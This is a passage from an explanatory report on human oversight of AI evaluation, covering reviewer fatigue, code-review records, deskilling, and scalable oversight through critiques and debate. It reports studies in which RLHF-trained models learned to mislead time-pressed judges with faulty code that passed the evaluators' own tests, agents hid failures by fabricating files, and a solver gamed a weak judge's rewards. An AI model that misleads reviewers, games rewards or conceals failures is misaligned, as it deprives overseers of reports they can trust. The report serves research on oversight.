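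Reviewers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In a 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right, but a reviewer who trusted the weakest tests in SWE-Bench Pro would have approved incomplete repairs. More explanation doesn't necessarily help, because people rarely examine every detail and a confident explanation can anchor their judgment.

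The last problem is a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing and what its actions imply. People who do a task themselves maintain this awareness as they go. People who only watch tend to lose it, and then have to rebuild it at the moment something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. (The operator's skills fade as well, which is a separate loss.)

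Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. The first is that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission partway through a plan. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second reason is stronger, because people learn when to trust a tool by using the same tool repeatedly, and developers now replace frontier models every few weeks or months. However, some of the evidence about current agents consists of users' own accounts, so nobody knows how large these effects are in an evaluation team.

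### What code-review records show

Code review is one of the few places where researchers can measure human attention, because it leaves a record. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and colleagues can comment on individual lines before somebody merges the change into the project.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collected these records from public projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. By the final quarter, 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI use, such as a coding agent's signature. The median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code as in early 2024.

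The researchers treated 42 accounts as a separate group because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The table compares them with the other accounts.

| | No AI detected | AI detected | High-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes reviewed by a person, early 2024 | 77% | – | 49% |
| Merged changes reviewed by a person, June 2026 | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| The same, with projects weighted by their core contributors | 78% | 78% | 44% |
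| Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | 4.0 | – | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Across all three groups, the share of merged changes that a person reviewed fell from about 76% to 68%. Almost all of the drop came from the high-volume accounts, whose share of merged changes roughly tripled to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, so the figures don't show how much of the accounts' code was written by AI.

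The review rates also depend on how they are averaged. Pooling every change gives the most weight to the busiest projects. When the researchers instead weighted projects by their number of core contributors, the gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared. By that measure, the rate for high-volume accounts did not clearly fall either: it ranged from 37% to 45% in early 2024 and was 44% in June 2026, with wide margins of error. The low rates therefore seem to come mainly from projects that merge many changes per contributor, rather than from a general habit of merging AI's work unread.

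The fall in comments is more robust. By June 2026, changes with no detected AI received 46% as many comments per thousand lines as such changes had in early 2024, and AI-assisted changes received 36% of that same baseline. In the 332 projects active throughout, the figures were 52% and 36%.

But the number of comments per line falls when changes get longer, even if reviewers work just as hard. Judging by the published totals, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 where no AI was detected and 770 where it was. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups. Some of the extra lines may need little comment, because the count includes automatically generated files. AI reviewers may also be raising points that people used to raise.

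Imperfect detection also confounds the comparison. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group with no detected AI certainly contains some AI-written code, which may be one reason its comment rate fell almost as much as the other group's. Public projects also differ from the private work of frontier developers. Bodkin and colleagues use the figures to argue for comprehension audits, which are oral examinations of whether staff understand their AI-assisted work. But they warn that a falling comment rate does not prove a loss of understanding.

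*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated pull requests on GitHub with human-written ones in the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. People who took part often gave an agent instructions instead of judging the code themselves. A project can therefore have many reviews but very little human judgement in them.

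*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, without AI, contributors who owned none of the code waited longer for approval than core members. When people worked with AI, projects approved these outsiders' changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Polished code may hide a contributor's inexperience, although the nature of the tasks could also explain the difference.

### Twice the output with no rise in the reversion rate

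Lighter review would matter less if AI-assisted work contained fewer errors, or if automated reviewers caught them. The best evidence for either possibility comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

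The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

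If those shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes without a human comment quadrupled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, but the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before. That looks more like a limit on reviewers' attention than an improvement in the code.

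Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-assisted change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. This counts against the assumption that every lost human review lets more errors through, at least in ordinary commercial software.

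Reversions include only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. They leave out defects that nobody has found, code that will be hard to maintain, and faults that a later patch repairs. Reversions per developer rose 1.4-fold, but the share of changes that were reverted fell because all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, and without the company's records of reported faults, the researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

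Reversions would be an even weaker signal for evaluation software. Customers complain when a payment page breaks, but if a scoring script starts to drop the worst transcripts, the model's results improve and nobody has an obvious reason to look for the faulty change.

### When training rewards approval

Reviewers' mistakes can also shape the models they review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. If people approve wrong answers that sound right, the model can learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

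In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody intends it. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so most readers could only have skimmed the text and relied on the model's argument.

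Training barely improved the model's accuracy but made the readers approve its answers more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The reward in this training was based on people's judgements of this particular task. With a general reward based on public ratings of chatbots, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

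In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human approval, because a pilot study had shown that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Its code became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

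The models were small even for 2024, and the deadlines were short, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would mislead an expert with a few hours to check its work. The mechanism is still relevant because release schedules also put evaluators under time pressure. It also doesn't require a model with bad intentions. The researchers tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model, and it did no better than chance on these errors.

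Mitchell and colleagues have since extended the argument to AI agents. They describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed one. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make the next supervisor less likely to look closely.

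Two studies from 2026 that they cite are consistent with parts of it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and Guo and colleagues found that agents sometimes concealed failures from their users, for example by fabricating files. Neither finding shows that approvals from tired raters caused the behaviour. Developers can avoid tired raters by having AI models give the ratings, but people then have less chance to correct what the models learn.

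### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to object if nobody considers the objections.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the system, the risk and the possible remedies to choose a suitable one.
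- **Self-control:** they can decide freely, keep their attention on the task and carry out their decision.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Real cases often meet some of these conditions but not others. OpenAI's responders could have stopped the evaluation in which agents were using a message board, but they did not understand what the board meant. METR's reviewers learned a great deal about Opus 4.6, but by then the model was in public use. An engineer whose own deadline depends on the change they are reviewing may have power, knowledge and a clear head, but also a reason to approve it.

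Self-control is the condition that matters most for approval fatigue. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. On this view, it makes little sense to hire a conscientious person, give them thousands of routine approvals and then blame them for not concentrating.

The four conditions come from argument rather than measurement, and an organisation could persuade itself that its reviewers meet all of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, proposes the stricter standard of judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Counting completed reviews would not be enough to show this.

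Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns several of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk AI systems, though those duties do not yet apply. Developers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output and override or stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The article is a prominent attempt to define human oversight in law, but it covers high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't directly govern a developer's own tests of a new model.

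Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how much an overseer must understand. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind list what overseers should be able to do, with little attention to whether anyone could do it at every decision. Knowing about automation bias, for example, does not make the two-hundredth request of the day easier to read. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that the Act assumes oversight works without offering evidence, leaving standards bodies to work out what would make it meaningful.

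### Responsibility without power

An organisation can satisfy a rule requiring human review by appointing a reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to do the job. Manheim and Homewood describe this as a "veneer of human oversight" over an essentially automated process.

After analysing 41 policy documents, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people can reliably catch a system's errors, so a reviewer's presence may only make a flawed system look acceptable. Critics also find it ironic to build a system to outperform human experts and then appoint those experts to correct it. Green wanted institutions to provide evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

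Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught automated systems' errors in several studies, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. The record in AI evaluation is also mixed, but human review can add something, since engineers caught faults in SWE-Bench Pro that AI agents had missed.

Gaube and colleagues accept that poor oversight creates an illusion of control, and recommend spreading the work across several layers. Some people would check individual outputs, while others would look for patterns over weeks or enforce the rules. This would make the system less dependent on one tired person, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. The code-review studies count reviews, comments and reversions, but none measures the share of known errors that reviewers caught.

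A nominal reviewer may also take the blame when a system they could neither understand nor control goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An evaluator who signs a report on 12,500 transcripts but had time to read only 100 would be in this position if a serious failure turned up in the rest.

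Bodkin and colleagues have to answer this objection because their proposal would hold staff responsible for understanding AI-assisted work. They reply that the people who direct such work are supposed to understand it, that the duty would fall on a team rather than one person, and that nobody would be disciplined for failing. This answer is reasonable where a team sets its own pace but weaker where managers set a target such as doubling output, because reviewers then have little control over how much they must understand.

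Removing accountability altogether could make reviewers less careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But this effect may depend on having a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. People in that position have less reason to check carefully, even when their employer reminds them that they are responsible.

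Sterz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by argument. They hold that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacks any one of these is a poor safeguard and can't fairly be blamed for the failure. Much of the responsibility then lies with whoever designed the job.

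## What is lost when evaluators no longer understand the subject

Reviewers need knowledge of the subject to recognise errors, however much time and authority they have. People gain and keep much of that knowledge by doing work that AI now does for them.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants, concerns operators' skill as well as their awareness. Operators used to maintain their skills by running the plant themselves. Once automation did that work, they needed those skills only when it failed, which is when the job is hardest. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching may in effect have become inexperienced. Bainbridge thought the same was true of knowledge, since people remember best what they use often, and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators get the least practice on the most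 reliable systems, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

The early automated plants also had a temporary advantage, because their supervisors had once run them by hand. Later operators would never get that chance. Frontier AI developers probably have a similar advantage now, because their senior evaluators learned to write tests and read results before models could do much of either.

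Losing a skill, or deskilling, is a different problem from never acquiring it. A virologist who stops reading transcripts for a year may get rusty, but may well notice and can probably recover with practice. Someone who joined the team last year and has always had a model explain the results has no skill to recover and no earlier standard for comparison. Mitchell and colleagues warn of both problems. They add that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Evaluators often work just outside their own field, because a single test of biological risk can involve virology, statistics and software.

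### Where an evaluation depends on knowing the subject

In a hypothetical test, evaluators check whether a model can help a novice rescue a failed polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine way of copying a stretch of DNA. In PCR, short pieces of DNA called primers have to attach to the target, which they do only if the mixture cools to a suitable temperature. The evaluators give the model a protocol that sets this temperature far too high, tell it that the experiment produced no DNA, and ask what went wrong.

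Evaluators first have to decide which threat is worth testing. Someone who has worked in a laboratory knows that novices can usually find a protocol, but get stuck when it fails and there is nobody to ask. Someone without that experience is more likely to test whether the model can recite the protocol. The model would score highly, but the score would be a poor measure of how much it helps a novice, because the protocol is in any textbook.

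Writing the task takes knowledge too. A dead enzyme or damaged DNA would also leave the novice with no product, so the author has to rule these out, for instance by stating that a control reaction with the same enzyme and DNA but different primers worked. An author who doesn't know the other possible causes will mark some good answers wrong, as the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

Suppose the model gets 48 of 50 such questions right, including five from which the author accidentally left out the temperature. An evaluator who knows PCR and looks at those five will see that the model must have guessed or already seen the answers, but one who doesn't know PCR could easily accept the 96% score as valid.

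Evaluators' lack of understanding may do the most damage when they label answers to check an AI grader. One wrong answer to the PCR question recommends a "hot-start" enzyme, a real remedy for a different problem. Suppose 100 of 200 answers are wrong, and the grader catches 70 of them but misses the 30 that sound most expert. A labeller who knows the subject marks all 100 as wrong and measures the grader's sensitivity as 70%. A labeller fooled by the same 30 marks only the other 70 as wrong, and because the grader caught all of those, its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Labelling more answers would not reveal the mistake, and the Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for it because the formula depends on the labels.

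Finally, suppose the next model scores ten points lower because it assumes a newer enzyme that works best at a higher temperature, while the answer key assumes an older one. The scripts run, the harness logs no errors, and the AI grader follows the key. Another AI model might find the fault if somebody asked it whether the key was out of date, but a person would need some knowledge of the chemistry to think of asking.

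*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that organisations could train overseers to detect AI failures without making them specialists in the task. This works for some failures, since someone who knows no biology can still see from a transcript that the model opened the answer file. But it works better for catching misconduct than for catching bad advice.

### Evidence from programmers, doctors and essay writers

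The strongest evidence that people fail to acquire skills comes from programming, which is also the field closest to evaluators' own work on test software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how developers learned Trio, a Python library unfamiliar to them. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Participants had 35 minutes to build two features, then took a quiz without AI.

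The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and explain an error. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The group without AI made more errors while working, and Shen and Tamkin suspect they learned to debug by fixing them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

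| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
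| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than participants who had no AI, and the other three averaged about 33%. Participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, so the results do not establish that asking questions protects learning. Shen and Tamkin do not claim that the approach caused the difference.

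The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it can't show how much anyone would have learned over a year. The blogger Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objected to readers who treated the study as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who are new to a tool and in a hurry can finish a job with AI without learning what they would need to know to check the work.

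Other programming studies have mixed results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of the 26 students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of the 29 who used it. By a later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But the students without AI had spent about 24 minutes on the work, compared with 16 for the AI group, and remembering a line is only a rough sign of understanding it.

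*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help made no difference to how well people answered questions about code. It slowed their reactions to a separate signal by 11%, a sign of heavier mental load, but their questionnaire answers showed no significant increase in workload. If evaluators are similar, asking them would be a poor way to find out whether AI makes review easier.

The best-known study of deskilling, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so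 inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the decline. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it, which could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study also couldn't separate a loss of skill from a loss of attention in doctors who had grown used to AI pointing things out. It gives good reason to check for deskilling, but this kind of before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the decline.

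A 2025 study of essay writing provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity with scalp sensors. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions is linked.

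Critics objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting. Weaker connectivity may also mean only that people were doing less work, as one would expect when a machine writes the essay. The result most relevant to lasting harm came from a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and again showed weaker connectivity. Only 18 people took part, and the ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time, while the comparison group had already done so three times.

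These studies concern other kinds of work, so applying their findings to AI evaluators is an inference. The inference is reasonable for a junior engineer who has an agent repair a scoring script, because that task closely resembles the one in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but it is much weaker for a senior biologist judging a model's advice.

### What laboratory staff say about their own work

Some people at frontier developers report that they are losing touch with what they produce. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he adds that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and admits that he barely looks at raw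 code anymore.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as writing that staff have little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. Roon estimated that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

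These three accounts were chosen by researchers arguing for more checks on understanding, so they can't show how common the experience is. Selsam's account is reliable on Selsam's own habits, but less so on those of engineers across the company. People can also understand a system without reading its code, as managers of large projects have always had to. Still, the accounts are consistent with each other, and none of the three people had an obvious reason to make their own work sound less careful than it was.

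Selsam's statement also describes coding as dramatically faster with AI, but lists designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments among the remaining bottlenecks. An evaluation is often an ambiguous experiment. If researchers used to learn to interpret such experiments partly by handling the code and data themselves, they may be giving up that practice before AI can take over the judgement.

### A minimum level of understanding

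*Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least understanding that a person in a given role needs for their oversight to be more than a formality. The threshold has three parts, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. In the PCR test, an evaluator would need to find what is wrong with a fluent answer (verification), work out unaided why the reaction failed (reconstruction), and recognise when the evidence is too thin to score the answer (boundary awareness).

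This standard doesn't require keeping every old skill. A programmer would have to know what a program assumes and how it could fail, but not remember the exact syntax of a language. A doctor could rely on AI to diagnose patients, but would have to notice contradictions and know when to call for help. The skills to keep are harder to separate from the rest than they seem, though, because the checks that Lin and colleagues suggest for doctors include listing the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosing.

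They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than gradually. While AI fills the gaps in people's knowledge, tests pass and nothing seems wrong. Then an unusual failure occurs, and nobody can reconstruct what happened. In their view, more accurate AI would not remove the danger, because rarer failures give people less practice and fewer chances to notice these gaps.

Lin and colleagues offer no data showing a sudden collapse and no figure for the threshold. A team that loses knowledge slowly may well discover the loss suddenly. To see how, suppose diagnosing a fault takes eight separate pieces of knowledge, and an evaluator has a 90% chance of knowing each one. The evaluator then has a 43% chance of knowing all eight. If the chance for each piece falls to 80%, the chance of knowing all eight falls to 17%, and at 70% it is only 6%. The decline is steep but has no natural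 threshold, so somebody would have to choose the minimum, and the choice would depend on how much harm a missed fault could do.

Measuring whether people meet this standard is possible but laborious. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training. The other is to watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the system correctly. A checklist takes less work, but an evaluator could satisfy every item and still mark the hot-start answer as correct.

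Lin and colleagues favour checks without AI assistance, such as asking an engineer to diagnose a planted bug. Such a test needs many bugs to be reliable. Suppose a team wants to pass evaluators who would diagnose 80% of planted bugs and fail those who would diagnose only 60%. With 20 bugs and a pass mark of 14, it would pass about 91% of the first group but also 25% of the second. With 50 bugs and a pass mark of 36, it would pass about 94% of the first group and 5% of the second. At an hour per bug, the longer test would take each evaluator more than a working week.

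A good result would also be hard to interpret if the planted faults were too easy to find. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a trial of their proposed comprehension audits found no gaps in staff's understanding, this might mean that staff understood their work or that the audit was too weak to reveal the gaps. The same test should therefore include some faults that known experts often miss.

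An AI's wrong answer may mislead even evaluators who know the subject. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which incorrect AI suggestions pulled readers towards the wrong diagnosis whatever their level of experience. A team would therefore need to test whether evaluators can find an error by themselves and whether they still find it when the AI shows them a confident wrong verdict.

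### Trusting tools and changing skills

People have always relied on tools they don't fully understand. Many biologists use statistical tests they could not derive, and many physicists run simulations without being experts in the underlying numerical methods. Science would stop if everyone had to understand everything they used, so requiring evaluators to understand AI-assisted work can seem unusually strict.

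But these scientists are also trusting the specialists who have studied the statistical test for decades, know when it fails, and have reputations to lose if they are wrong about it. The test will also behave the same way next year, whereas a frontier model may be replaced within months, and its developers can't fully explain what it does. Evaluations are supposed to give everyone else a reason to trust the model, so if the evaluators take its work on trust, nobody has done the checking that others rely on.

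The objection holds for parts of the job. An evaluator can use a sandbox without knowing how its software works, as long as someone on the team does. They can also accept a machine-checked proof without following every step, but they still have to understand what it proves.

A related reply is that skills change rather than disappear. Few programmers now write machine code, because compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, took over that work decades ago. People did not lose control of software as a result. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI shrinks the executing part while the other two resist automation. On this view, evaluators would spend less time on scripts and more on choosing which threats to test for and interpreting results.

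Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they found and fixed bugs, and solved hard problems independently, about as much with AI as without it. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), participants who had AI succeeded more often at changing an unfamiliar system. One participant who planned carefully did very well with AI, while another, who started giving it instructions almost at once and left most of the coding to it, failed.

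However, developers in the same survey also said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often to see how it ran, felt less control over its design and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. These are reports of how people work, so they can't show whether anyone has become worse at fixing bugs. But reading documentation and stepping through code are ways programmers come to understand a system.

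The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it seems because a compiler follows fixed rules to translate decisions that a programmer has already made. A model that writes a scoring script makes some of the decisions itself, such as whether a run that timed out counts as a failure. An evaluator who no longer writes scripts has to know enough to realise that the model made that choice.

Junior evaluators learn to recognize implausible results partly by producing and correcting many of their own. If AI takes over that work, a team could keep its experienced evaluators for years while training nobody to replace them. *The Industrialization of Research* warns that AI could break the cycle in which students become researchers and then mentors. It compares AI's effect on science with the arrival of factories, when craft skills disappeared within a generation.

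Avoiding this might take little extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who asked the assistant only about concepts took on average two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 65% instead of 39%. A team could ask its junior staff to work that way on some tasks, though the experiment did not test whether people learn as much when told to do so.

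## Ways of using AI to help people judge AI

Evaluators who hand their checking to AI may lose the skill to check the AI's work. But without AI, much of the evidence will go unread, including most transcripts.

People are sometimes worse judges than AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI grader that could search the web with 475 people recruited online. Both judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI grader was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%, so replacing the grader with one of these people per sentence would have about doubled the errors. People often disagreed with one another, and taking the majority view on each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%. The participants were not specialist fact-checkers, and the correct answers came from more careful human raters, so the best people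 may still outperform the grader.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use AI's speed and accuracy while leaving people with judgements they can make. This work is known as scalable oversight, and most of it is still experimental. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, although automated audits, which have much the same aim, are in regular use.

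### Critiques

In the simplest method, one model criticises another's answer and a judge decides whether the criticism is right. This helps because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. By 2024, researchers had shown that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

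*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when a critic helps a weak model judge a stronger one. The strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weak model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with input from the solver alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

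The critic did not help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once they had a critique to read, the judges in these pairings also did much less checking of their own and relied on the critic's opinion, much as a person with automation bias would.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were AI models working on problems with known answers. Still, before relying on a critic, a team could test whether it spots errors better than the team's evaluators do, and whether the evaluators check the critic's claims. The evaluators have to decide whether each reported flaw is real, so the method fails when they can't tell, or when the critic has the same blind spot as the model it criticises and misses the flaw.

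### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were weaker and less consistent.

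The best recent evidence with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the wider topic. Reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

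This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 questioned an adviser. With groups of that size, chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. Combining several people's answers helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

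Debate had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human participants. But the results were still mixed when the researchers told models to start from particular true or false beliefs.

The experiment also produced some evidence against the assumption that truth has the advantage. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where judges in a correct minority switched 11.1% of the time and those in an incorrect minority switched 27.8% of the time.

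People can also be swayed by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring on an early claim. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so manipulations chosen without this test would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for techniques that sway judges.

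Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each answer deserved a reward. The solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the solver trained on the correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

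At first, however, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also restricted how clearly it could explain a real error. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less adversarial approach, where the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler claims that a weak judge can check.

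### Dividing cases between people and AI

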